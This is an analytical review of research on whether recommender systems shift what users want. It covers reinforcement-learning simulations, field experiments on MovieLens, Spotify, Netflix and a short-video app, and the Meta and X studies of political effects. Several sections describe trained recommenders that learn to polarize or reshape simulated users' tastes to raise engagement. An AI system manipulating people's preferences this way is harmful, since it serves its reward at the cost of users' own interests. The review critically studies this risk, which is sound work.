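For comparison, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a much cruder recommender that picks sources at random for the first ten articles, then always picks the source with the best click rate so far. It got about as many clicks as the trained recommender. They find this worrying because training kept producing the manipulative strategy even though a safer one would have done nearly as well.

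It also suggests that the manipulation wasn't worth much. Suppose each opposing article raises a strong left-wing reader's chance of clicking left-wing articles by a tenth. The trained recommender might then offer four left-wing and four centrist articles, seven right-wing ones, and 15 left-wing ones at the 75% limit:

4 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.1 + 15 × 0.75 = 13.95 clicks

In its random opening, the cruder recommender offers about three right-wing articles, which raises the reader's chance of clicking left-wing articles to 53%. If it then settles on the left-wing source, it gets about 2.2 clicks from the first ten articles and 20 × 0.53 = 10.6 from the rest, or about 13 in all. So it also polarizes its readers, though less and without planning to.

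A simulated recommender can easily find an advantage of about one click in 14 because it can train for as long as the researchers like. They also chose a simple form of Q-learning that is certain to approach the best strategy eventually. They avoided the deep-learning version, which is more practical for large platforms, because it might have settled on a safe strategy that was nearly as good.

### Moving people to where they are predictable

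The study that Russell cited to the Senate, by Carroll and colleagues, simulated something closer to his claim that a system will steer people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. It represents tastes and items as directions on a circle, like points of the compass. An item's value to a user is 1 if it lies in exactly the direction of the user's taste, 0 if it is at right angles, and −1 if it is in the opposite direction. Engagement is the value of whatever the user chooses.

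At each step the user gets a feed and has to choose one item from it. The probability of choosing an item is proportional to

(its share of the feed) × e^(β × value)

where β measures how consistently people choose what they like. Suppose half of a feed matches a user's taste perfectly and the other half lies at right angles to it. With β = 1 the user picks a matching item 73% of the time. With β = 4 it is 98%.

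Carroll and colleagues made β, which controls how reliably users pick what suits them, depend on the user's taste. β peaks at 4 for tastes around 270° and has a lower peak of 1 around 80°. The simulated users start near 130°. A system that can move them to 270° will get more engagement, because users there choose more reliably.

In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users' tastes shift to suit what they expect to see. Someone whose feed is mostly one kind of item expects more of the same, and tends to develop a taste for it. A cricket fan who sees little but football, for example, might come to like football. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

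The simulation compared a myopic recommender (γ = 0) with a long-horizon one (γ = 0.99). The long-horizon recommender reached an engagement of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for the myopic one, by moving users far from their original tastes and concentrating them in one region of the circle. The myopic recommender had the same kind of effect, but much weaker.

Engagement doesn't measure whether such a change is bad, since a system that replaces a user's tastes and then satisfies the new ones still gets a top score. Carroll and colleagues therefore also judged the chosen items by the tastes each user started with and by the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations. They call the change under random recommendations a *natural preference shift* and treat it as an approximation to what would happen with no recommender.

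| Recommender | Value by current taste (engagement) | Value by original taste | Value by "natural" taste | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Users of the long-horizon recommender ended up making choices that they would have been indifferent to, on balance, under their original tastes and would have disliked under their "natural" tastes.

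The penalized recommenders lose points for moving users away from their original and "natural" tastes. In practice, Carroll and colleagues trained them on the combined score, so the 16.05 is not independent evidence that this system is better for people. It shows that long-horizon training can do well on all three standards at once when the reward includes them. The penalized system's engagement was 30% lower than that of the unpenalized long-horizon system and slightly lower than that of the myopic one. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a company that depends on engagement might not.

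The "natural" standard has problems too. In this simulation, even random recommendations moved most users towards the other peak, around 80°. On a real platform, a random feed would contain whatever people had posted, which engagement ranking may already have changed. The standard also penalizes changes that people welcome, such as when a recommender leads someone to jazz and a random feed never would have. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and treat natural shifts as a region known to be fairly safe and a large departure from it as a reason to investigate.

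A real platform can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer them from past choices and predict how a new recommender would change them. They gave the network the correct formula for how users choose. It correctly ranked the penalized long-horizon recommender above the unpenalized one, but it estimated the unpenalized one's value, judged by users' "natural" tastes, at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. A company relying on these estimates would have known which system was safer, but would have missed much of the harm the other one did.

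### What the assumptions decide

In both simulations, the researchers built in the weakness that the recommender exploits. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a rule that opposing articles polarize partisans. They based it on studies of social media users but call their version greatly simplified. Carroll and colleagues included regions where people are more predictable. They say they chose the set-up "such that an RL system would act on its incentives to manipulate preferences", and that real settings may lack this property.

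The same algorithms would behave differently if the simulated users followed different rules. If opposing articles made partisans more moderate, and so less likely to click on their own side's articles, Q-learning could get more clicks by avoiding opposing articles. If people with broad interests were the most predictable, long-horizon training might broaden everyone's interests. Carroll and colleagues' simulation also represents preferences as positions on a circle, which has no extremes, so its result doesn't support Russell's premise that people with extreme political views are easier to predict.

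The simulations show that a system can learn to manipulate simulated users without any knowledge of psychology, which answers one objection to Russell. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender learned to do it from six running counts. It could have failed, since the algorithm had to connect an unpopular article with clicks that came ten articles later. But no simulation can establish whether real people can be changed in the way this manipulation requires, or whether real platforms train their systems in the way it requires. Carroll and colleagues write that nobody has yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice, so CITRIS overstated their result.

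Some of the conditions were also unusually favourable to manipulation. Carroll and colleagues gave their recommenders running estimates of each user's taste, to speed up training. Neither simulation lets users leave. Kasirzadeh and Evans's partisans are shown about seven articles that they mostly don't want, and Carroll and colleagues' users must choose something from every feed. A real user might close the app after the fourth unwelcome article. The system would then lose all the later clicks the strategy was meant to produce, which would make training less likely to favour that strategy.

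### Drift without a plan

In other simulations, the recommender does not plan, but its recommendations still change users' interests. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulated a user who sees five items at a time and is more likely to click on the ones that interest them more. For about half of the items, clicking raises the user's interest a little and passing the item over lowers it. For the rest, clicking lowers the user's interest and passing the item over raises it.

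The simulation compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps. One knows the user's current interests exactly and always shows the five items that best match them, which maximizes immediate engagement. Another ignores current interests and shows the items whose appeal grows fastest with clicks, which maximizes engagement in the long run. Two others learn from clicks and experiment, and the last recommends at random.

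All the recommenders except the random one soon narrowed the user's interests to the five items that clicks reinforce most. The one that maximized long-run engagement did so fastest, followed by the perfect myopic one, so planning affected the speed of the change more than its result. The user's final interests alone wouldn't reveal which of these recommenders had been used. Random recommendations also changed the user's interests, though slowly, which is another reason to doubt that they can stand in for having no recommender.

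Jiang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a user's interest in an item will become extreme if the system keeps showing it forever, and they suggest a steady supply of new items as a remedy. But the user in their model never tires of anything, whereas real people get sick of songs they once played every day.

A recommender can polarize people even if it assumes their preferences are fixed. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed such a system with users who are drawn towards whatever it recommends. Its assumption prevents it from planning to change preferences, but it could still polarize users if it relied heavily on what it had already learned and rarely tried other recommendations.

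People's preferences actually change in all these models, but Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) held them fixed in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. Their 100 simulated users choose items partly by taste and partly by position in the ranking. An item in tenth place must seem more than six times as valuable as the item in first place before a user will choose it. The system retrains on these choices as if they reflected taste alone, although its own earlier rankings helped to produce them.

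The users' behaviour became more alike without making them better off, and the users who benefited least tended to converge most. According to the summary in *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a software tool for such simulations, users became more alike than they would have if everyone had received the recommendations that best matched their tastes. Since nobody's tastes could change in this model, a narrowing of what people click on isn't enough to show that their tastes have drifted. They may want the same things as before but find them further down the page.

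### Does following recommendations narrow what people buy?

Recent simulations use more realistic data but still depend heavily on how the researchers model choice. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) started from real Amazon purchases. It found that recommendations made each person's shopping more varied but concentrated purchases overall on fewer products, as people often moved towards the same popular ones.

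A few months later, most of the same researchers revised the first half of that finding. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated two years of shopping on Amazon and listening on the music site Last.fm, with eight recommenders that retrained regularly. They varied the share of choices that came from recommendations, from none to all. At the end, simulated users who followed recommendations more often generally had more varied habits, especially on Last.fm. But within each simulation, individual variety fell over time, whatever the share.

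Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume. However, variety also fell when nobody followed recommendations. When simulated users choose for themselves, 40% of their options are things they have often chosen before and another 40% are things popular with everyone. Habit and popularity could therefore cause this narrowing without a recommender.

The effect on the whole market is easier to attribute to the recommenders. Barlacchi and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all products sell equally and approaches 1 if a single product gets all the sales. With one recommender on the Amazon data, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. On Last.fm the differences were small. The effect also varied by algorithm, so recommender systems did not have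 a single effect.

### Users who stop clicking

Most of these simulated users accept whatever they are recommended, but *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models one who resists. Each person has an original opinion between −1 and 1. After a click, the person's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, their neighbours' opinions and the recommended item. If the person doesn't click, the item is left out of the average. The resisting user clicks less often each time their opinion has moved too far from the original.

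Suppose everyone starts at 0, the platform always recommends items at 1, and the weights are 0.5 for the original opinion, 0.3 for the neighbours and 0.2 for the item. People who always click end up at

0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 0.29

Once a user stops clicking, only their original opinion and their neighbours influence them, in the ratio 5 to 3, and their opinion ends up at 0.375 × 0.29 = 0.11. Resisting in this way removes more than half of the shift. The rest remains because the neighbours are still clicking.

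Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if the outside pull is strong enough, the resisting user's clicking falls to zero in the long run. This defence also deprives the user of everything enjoyable on the platform. It requires people to notice that their opinions have moved, which is difficult if each nudge is as small as Russell supposes. Still, a platform that manipulates its users loses clicks from anyone who resists, and both of the manipulation simulations leave out that loss.

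### A ranking model tested on people

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) based its simulated users on an experiment with 432 Americans. Participants saw randomly ordered lists of ten news articles about the same event, each labelled left, centre or right. They chose one article to read and said whether they would like or share it. They were somewhat more likely to click on articles near the top and on articles from their own side. Those with extreme views were the most likely to say they would like or share the article, at nearly 50%, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

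D'Ignazi and colleagues put these measurements into a simple model of a ranking in which articles rise and fall with their popularity. The model predicted that extreme articles would do better if likes and shares counted for more, and if left, centre and right each had their own ranking. People with strong views would push extreme articles up their side's list, and moderates on that side would then click on them because they were near the top.

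An experiment tested the prediction on 1,534 new participants, whose clicks changed the order that later participants saw. In one version, everyone shared a ranking based on clicks alone. In the other, each political group had its own ranking, and an article that someone liked or shared gained 101 points instead of 1. The second version increased clicks on extreme articles from the participant's own side by about 20%, among both left- and right-leaning people, mostly in place of clicks on centrist articles. Extreme right-wing articles had an average position of 7.7 in the shared ranking and 3.2 in the right-leaning group's ranking. The pattern of clicks closely matched the simulated one, with a correlation of 0.97.

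This is much better support than the other simulations have, although the second version used the most extreme settings that D'Ignazi and colleagues had simulated. The experiment also introduced separate rankings and the reward for likes and shares at the same time. Separate rankings had the larger effect on polarization in the simulations, but D'Ignazi and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately on people. They ran each ranking only three times per topic, which was too few to compare whole runs statistically, so their tests rely on clicks within a run, which influence one another.

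In this experiment, moderates clicked on more extreme articles because other people's likes had moved those articles up the list. The ranking wasn't strategic, and the model behind it works even if nobody's views change. D'Ignazi and colleagues didn't measure whether reading the articles changed what participants believed or wanted to read next.

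## Do recommendations change what people want?

A researcher can look up every user's tastes in a simulation, but real people leave only clicks, ratings and survey answers, which can change for several reasons. Suppose the cricket fan is watching a lot of cycling after three months on a video site. The fan may have discovered a good cycling channel. The site may have moved cycling to the top of the page, which changes the options the fan sees. Watching the channel after dinner may have become a habit. Or the fan may now like cycling more, which is the preference shift that the drift claim requires.

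Taking the recommendations away helps separate these explanations. If only the menu changed, the fan should soon stop watching cycling. A habit would probably weaken over some weeks. But the fan will still know that the channel exists, so even a lasting change in viewing may come only from new information. The menu can also stay changed after the recommendations stop, as it did in an experiment on X that had a lasting effect on which accounts people followed.

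### Ratings that follow the prediction

The best-known laboratory evidence comes from *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), in which Adomavicius and colleagues describe three experiments. In two of them, participants watched television programmes and rated them straight afterwards. The rating a recommender system displayed acted as an anchor, pulling the viewers' own ratings towards it. The pull grew in proportion to how far the displayed rating was off. It also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they weren't just reacting to a number on the screen.

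This kind of anchoring can make a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme three stars, but gives it 3.4 after seeing the site's prediction of four. The site records an error of 0.6 instead of 1, and overestimates how much the viewer likes such programmes. The viewer appears more predictable, even though their preferences haven't changed.

The experiments don't show that anyone's tastes changed beyond the time they spent filling in a form. Cosley and colleagues had already given a reason for doubt in 2003, when they found that a displayed prediction could raise or lower people's ratings of films they had already seen (cited in Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, *The Value of Recommender Systems*, 2021). The prediction couldn't change how much people had enjoyed the films. It may have changed how they remembered them, but at least some of the effect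 was probably on what they reported.

The 2021 document was the plan for a field experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) report the results in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*. For each of more than 1,000 users, they took the 750 films with the highest predicted ratings and randomly divided them into three equally good groups. The site recommended films from the first group. It never recommended films from the second, but surveys asked users how much they expected to like some of them, which at least brought those films to mind. Films from the third group appeared in neither the recommendations nor the surveys.

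Over six months, users watched about 1.2% of the films in the third group, 1.4% of those shown to them only in surveys, and 3.0% of those eligible for recommendation, so being reminded that a film exists explains little of the effect. Recommendations also led people to open a film's details page much more often, and when users had been very unsure about a film, their expectations moved towards the site's prediction. Users seem to have treated the recommendation as information about whether they would like the film, which is sensible on a site that earns nothing from their choice.

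Watching a film also appeared to make people more certain about similar films, and people were more likely to watch films they felt certain about. Someone who tries one Korean thriller and likes it may therefore watch four more. In the click record, it would look as if their taste had narrowed, even if they would have loved Korean thrillers all along. Recommending a film had no such effect on beliefs about similar films.

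### Music, podcasts and variety

In an early study of music, *Recommender Systems and their Effects on Consumers*, Fleder, Hosanagar and Buja (2011) found that the variety of what people chose rose when they received recommendations. If recommendations narrowed people's tastes, that variety should have fallen. The researchers studied a free add-on to Apple's iTunes that suggested six artists similar to whichever one was playing. The add-on could read each user's song library, so they knew what people had collected before installing it. They compared 1,794 people who joined in March 2007 with 858 who joined later.

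After joining, the first group added about 182 songs each in two months, up from 120, and the number of artists they drew on rose by 41%. The later joiners added slightly fewer songs than before. Among people who used the add-on, the share of pairs with at least one artist in common also doubled from 23% to 46%, while it stayed at 19% among the later joiners.

Most of this increase came from people adding more songs, which made overlap more likely. When the researchers held the number of songs constant, the share rose only from 23% to 27%. They call this remaining increase a taste effect, but by taste they mean the mix of songs people added. Two people playing the same song would have got the same six suggestions, which could have produced the increase without any change in what people liked. People also chose when to join, and some may have joined because they were already becoming more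 interested in music.

A randomized experiment on Spotify gives better evidence about cause and effect, and it found less variety with personalized recommendations. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied 852,937 paying subscribers who had never played a podcast on the app. For two weeks in 2019, they all saw a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try". About half got podcasts chosen from their music history, and the rest got those most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

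The researchers measured each listener's variety by the formula

variety = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …)

where each s is the share of listening that goes to one category, such as comedy. Someone who divides their time equally between comedy and true crime scores 0.69, and someone who gives comedy 90% of it scores 0.33. Personalized recommendations increased the number of podcasts people played by 29%. Among people who played any, average variety was 11.5% lower than with the popular podcasts. Listeners also became less like each other, unlike the iTunes users, although part of the reason is that the comparison group had all been offered similar hits.

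Holtz and colleagues also found that variety was 3.3% lower in parts of the app that the experiment hadn't changed, such as search. They suggest that recommendations may affect people's preferences, but the result could easily be explained by people learning about shows from the recommendations. Spotify hid the shelf as soon as someone had played one podcast, so anyone who wanted the next episode had to find it elsewhere in the app.

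The differences shrank quickly once the experiment ended, and some disappeared. This is evidence against a lasting change in taste, at least after two weeks. But Spotify gave everyone the personalized shelf in late May, about four weeks after the experiment, which weakens the evidence because any remaining difference would have been harder to see.

Recommendations can also increase engagement just by getting better at finding what people already like. In a 2025 experiment with 8.6 million people, Netflix kept one group of subscribers on an old version of its recommender for 60 days while others got each improvement as it came out. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) report in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* that the improvements increased viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. The researchers, who all worked for Netflix, explain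 this with a model in which tastes never change. The experiment doesn't test that assumption, but its results fit Freitas-Groff's guess that the easiest gains come from serving people's existing preferences.

### Is it getting harder to leave a genre?

In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) tried to look for the incentive more directly by testing a theory close to Russell's, that companies profit from making customers easier to predict and so make it harder for them to change their preferences. The study applies Barrier-to-Exit, a measure other researchers had developed on MovieLens, to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018.

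The measure tracks a score for each reader in each category, such as thrillers. The score rises with the number of thrillers the reader rates and how highly they rate them. The measure finds periods in which this score falls from unusually high for that reader to unusually low. The barrier is the sum of the ordinary scores in between. It is low for a reader who drops thrillers abruptly and high for one who keeps rating them for a long time first.

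After adjusting for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the 20 years. But only about 50,000 of the roughly 15 million users in the original dataset had enough ratings and a large enough change in preferences for a barrier to be calculated. If Amazon had made it so hard to leave thrillers that some readers never did, those readers would be missing from the results.

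The study also had little data from the early years, and ratings are only a small part of what Amazon's recommender uses. Readers may have changed for reasons unrelated to Amazon, and the study has no comparison group of people who bought books without recommendations. Rystrøm concludes that it provides no "smoking gun" for manipulation. Rystrøm also describes earlier work on MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues, who found that the variety of films users came across fell slightly over time, but less for those who followed the recommendations. That comparison wasn't randomized either.

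### The sleep reminder that kept people up

Short-video apps are a harder case, because they choose hundreds of videos a day for each user and can learn from every swipe. A campaign on one of China's largest apps shows how difficult it is to tell a change in the user from a change in the system. In spring 2022 the company asked 28 celebrities to record videos telling people to go to sleep. For about a week, it gave these videos a small ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

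In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report that late-night use rose by 14.75% compared with the other users, and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender detected a taste for celebrity videos that some people already had. It had rarely shown them these videos, so it had little evidence that they liked them. After the campaign showed them one and they watched it, the system spent the following weeks recommending more of the categories that fans of celebrity videos also tended to watch. The share of recommendations going to games, for instance, rose by about 4%.

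People also became more likely to watch whatever the app recommended, in almost every category. This is consistent with the strategy claim that the system makes its users easier to satisfy. Luo and colleagues instead attribute it to the system getting better at choosing videos within each category. They point out that live stream use, which their experiment didn't affect, stayed the same, although a stronger general attachment to the app should have increased it.

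They also argue against habit as an explanation, because it would repeat people's old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of videos. But staying up late can be a habit regardless of what people watch, and the extra use was concentrated late at night. Their theory predicts the largest change in recommendations for people who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. Among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, the estimated increase in late-night use was 93%, which is surprisingly large for one video of less than thirty seconds.

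Other research gives some evidence for habit. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that heavy short-video use follows patterns similar to those of substance abuse. In the economic theory the paper draws on, past consumption makes people want more now. Recommending more varied videos reduced the problem in the paper's simulations. But usage records can't easily show that watching made people want to watch more later, because someone with a strong and constant interest will also watch a lot day after day.

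### Do people become more predictable?

None of these studies set out to measure whether recommendations make people more predictable. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly on a real platform, or to have shown that a deployed recommender chose items because they would have that effect. *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) says there has been very little work on how predictable users are. The lack of evidence only slightly weakens Russell's argument, since companies hold the records and have little reason to publish such a result.

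The Spotify experiment comes closest, because personalized recommendations made people's listening less varied, and so made the category of their next podcast somewhat easier to predict while the experiment lasted. But Spotify chose the recommendations in advance and didn't update them, so the system couldn't have learned during the experiment to narrow people's listening.

People who choose few niche items tend to be more predictable, according to *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026). This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a system could make its users easier to predict by steering them all towards hits. But Netflix's recommender improvements moved viewing away from the biggest hits, and people still watched more.

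### Two proposed tests

The discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum produced two ideas for more direct evidence. In one, Freitas-Groff suggested giving a recommender system to one group of people but not another, then putting both groups in the same environment to see whether the first had become more predictable. Freitas-Groff expected no difference, and thought that finding none would be interesting only if the test used a real platform's algorithm and data on the same scale.

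The researchers would have to base their predictions only on choices made in the new environment. Otherwise they would have months of extra click data from the recommender on the first group, and could predict those people better even if they hadn't changed. They would also need to measure how reliably people click, because Russell's argument depends on that kind of predictability.

If the first group were more predictable, recommendations would have changed people in some way, but Freitas-Groff acknowledged that the reason could be information. The researchers could reduce this problem by introducing both groups to the same channels before the final stage. Even then, the result would support the drift claim without settling the strategy claim. If the groups were equally predictable after a long enough exposure, that would count against the strategy claim for that system, since there would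 be no change for it to exploit.

Another commenter proposed testing the system instead of its users. Researchers would give the system two items to choose from, one that people are likely to click on and another that they are less likely to click on but that makes them more polarized if they do. The commenter wasn't sure that this was practical or that a natural example of the second item exists.

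Suppose video A has a 5% chance of a click and video B has a 3% chance but polarizes the people who watch it. Showing B instead of A loses an average of 0.02 immediate clicks. Since only 3% of people click on B, each of them would have to make about 0.67 extra clicks later (0.02 ÷ 0.03) to make up for this. If the system chose A, this might be because it was trained only on immediate clicks, or because polarizing people didn't bring in enough later ones. The result would count against the strategy claim for that system and video, but would be weak evidence about others.

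If the system often chose B, that would be the first sign of the strategy Russell describes, but there could be another explanation. The system might be trying out an unfamiliar video, or B might introduce people to a channel they return to. The researchers could add a video C, which also has a 3% chance of a click and leads to an equally good channel but doesn't change anyone's views. They would first have to show people B or C at random to check that only B polarizes them. If the system then chose B over A, and A over C, that would be hard to explain without B's effect on people's views.

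A company could run either test with methods it already has. The sleep-reminder campaign shows that a platform can promote one kind of video to a random group and follow the results for two months. Outside researchers could make the videos and recruit the viewers, but they would need the company's help to learn what its system would choose and how it had been trained.

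## Do engagement-driven feeds change political attitudes?

In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave outside researchers the kind of help such tests need, though for a different question. Seventeen academics worked with the company's researchers to study whether changing people's feeds around the US presidential election would change their politics. Their experiments test the side-effect claim because they measure political views rather than what people want to watch.

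### The 2020 election experiments

Three of the experiments changed the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers from late September to late December. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some people a chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds. For the experiment in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), by Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, Facebook estimated the political leanings of 23,377 users and moved everything from like-minded friends, Pages and groups down their feeds.

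| | Usual feed | Chronological | No reshares | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Facebook posts from the user's own side | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Share from the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Effect on affective polarization | – | None detected | None detected | None detected |

The chronological feed changed how long people spent on it and what they saw, as well as the order of posts. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), volunteers who kept the usual feed spent 73% more time on it each day than the average US user, while those with a chronological feed spent 37% more. The change therefore cut their time by about a fifth. On Facebook, the chronological group also saw 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy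 sources, but 43% less uncivil content. If untrustworthy and uncivil posts both make people more partisan, the increase in one and the decrease in the other could partly cancel out.

Removing reshares from people's Facebook feeds cut the political news they saw by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31%. People knew less about the news as a result, because most of the political news in their feeds had come from reshares, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change.

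The third experiment is the most direct test of whether echo chambers polarize people. On an average day, people with the usual feed saw 143 posts from their own side, and those with the changed feed saw 92 but engaged with a larger proportion of them. Nyhan and colleagues measured eight kinds of attitude, including affective polarization, extremity and belief in false claims about the election, and could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all of them. For affective polarization, they could have detected an effect as small as 0.019 SD. They also tested for effects in subgroups, such as people with extreme views or little political knowledge, and none of the 272 estimates was statistically significant.

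A later paper from the same project supports the same conclusion. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut people's exposure to repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70%. This had no measurable effect on attitudes, even among people who had been seeing a lot of content from these sources.

One reason may be that political posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's Facebook feed, and people could also hear about the election from television, friends and other sources. Nyhan and colleagues also point out that persuasion is difficult, perhaps especially during a bitter campaign. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* similarly notes that survey measures of stable attitudes rarely shift after short-term changes to a product.

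### A comparison feed that changed halfway through

Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit the spread of claims about voter fraud. The control group, which was meant to have the usual feed, therefore had a modified one for part of the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) criticized Guess and colleagues for not reporting this. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election.

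Guess and colleagues reported that the usual feed contained 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop and applied for the last seven of the experiment's 13 weeks, the usual feed would have contained about 32% less than the chronological one without them. This is a rough estimate, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and nobody outside Meta knows exactly when most of the measures took effect. It suggests that the criticism weakens the finding about misinformation but doesn't reverse it.

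The criticism is harder to apply to the results on attitudes. The emergency measures probably widened the gap in untrustworthy content between the two groups, and their attitudes still didn't diverge. But if Facebook's ordinary ranking polarizes people, comparing a chronological feed with a calmer version of that ranking could miss that effect. This is less of a problem for the other two experiments, because both groups in each kept a ranked feed and the measures presumably affected both.

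Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that their results might have been different if they had compared the usual ranking with something other than a chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues point out that this caveat doesn't cover a change in the usual feed during the experiment.

Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to observe it, said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence, but he also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). Two members of the team, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), reply to a stronger version of this charge in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. They agree that companies have too much power over access to data, but reject the accusation that the project let Meta control how the researchers coded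 their variables. The academics had the final say on the analysis and the text, and Meta couldn't block publication.

### Switching X's algorithm on

All three experiments took something away from people who had been using ranked feeds, in many cases for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that also tested the opposite change, moving people from a chronological feed to a ranked one, and got a different result. The researchers didn't need X's cooperation because X let its users choose between the two feeds. In July 2023 they recruited US users through YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for an average of seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one.

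Within each of these two groups, about half switched feeds and the rest kept the same feed. The table shows how those who switched differed from those who didn't, in standard deviations (SD). Positive numbers on the political measures mean more conservative views, except in the last row.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
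| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All questions on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of switching it off are. An effect of 0.12 SD would move a person from the middle of the sample only to about the 55th percentile. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky.

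The overall estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21, because relatively few people had been using the chronological feed. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the effect, while Democrats' views hardly moved. If that is right, Republicans and Democrats moved further apart on policy, although neither side came to like the other less. But the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

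A browser extension collected the first 100 posts in both a person's chronological feed and their ranked feed. Posts from news organizations made up 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the ranked one. The ranked feed had more posts from political activists (27%, compared with 22%) and more entertainment (52%, compared with 42%). Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were about 3% more likely. The average post in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as the average post in the chronological feed.

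### The accounts people kept following

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow partly explain why switching the algorithm on changes people's views but switching it off doesn't change them back. Suppose a cricket fan switches from a chronological feed to the ranked one, sees a funny post by a conservative activist they have never heard of, and follows the activist. If the fan later returns to the chronological feed, it will include the activist's posts.

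The data fit this explanation. Gauthier and colleagues could check the followed accounts of 556 people who had started with the chronological feed. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. There was no significant difference in how many followed liberal accounts or news outlets. The extension also showed that, after seven weeks on the ranked feed, the switchers' chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Among people who had been using the ranked feed, switching it off did not significantly change whom they followed.

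However, nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues infer that the effect lasts by comparing two groups who had already chosen different feeds. Chronological users were slightly older and more educated, and used X more for news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they acknowledge that differences in personality might explain it. People who deliberately avoid an algorithm may also react differently to it.

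Newly followed accounts can also explain only why an effect would last, not how it began. The algorithm showed people conservative posts throughout the seven weeks, whether or not they followed any new accounts, and those posts could have changed their views directly. People who changed their minds about Zelensky may then keep their new view regardless of what is in their feed.

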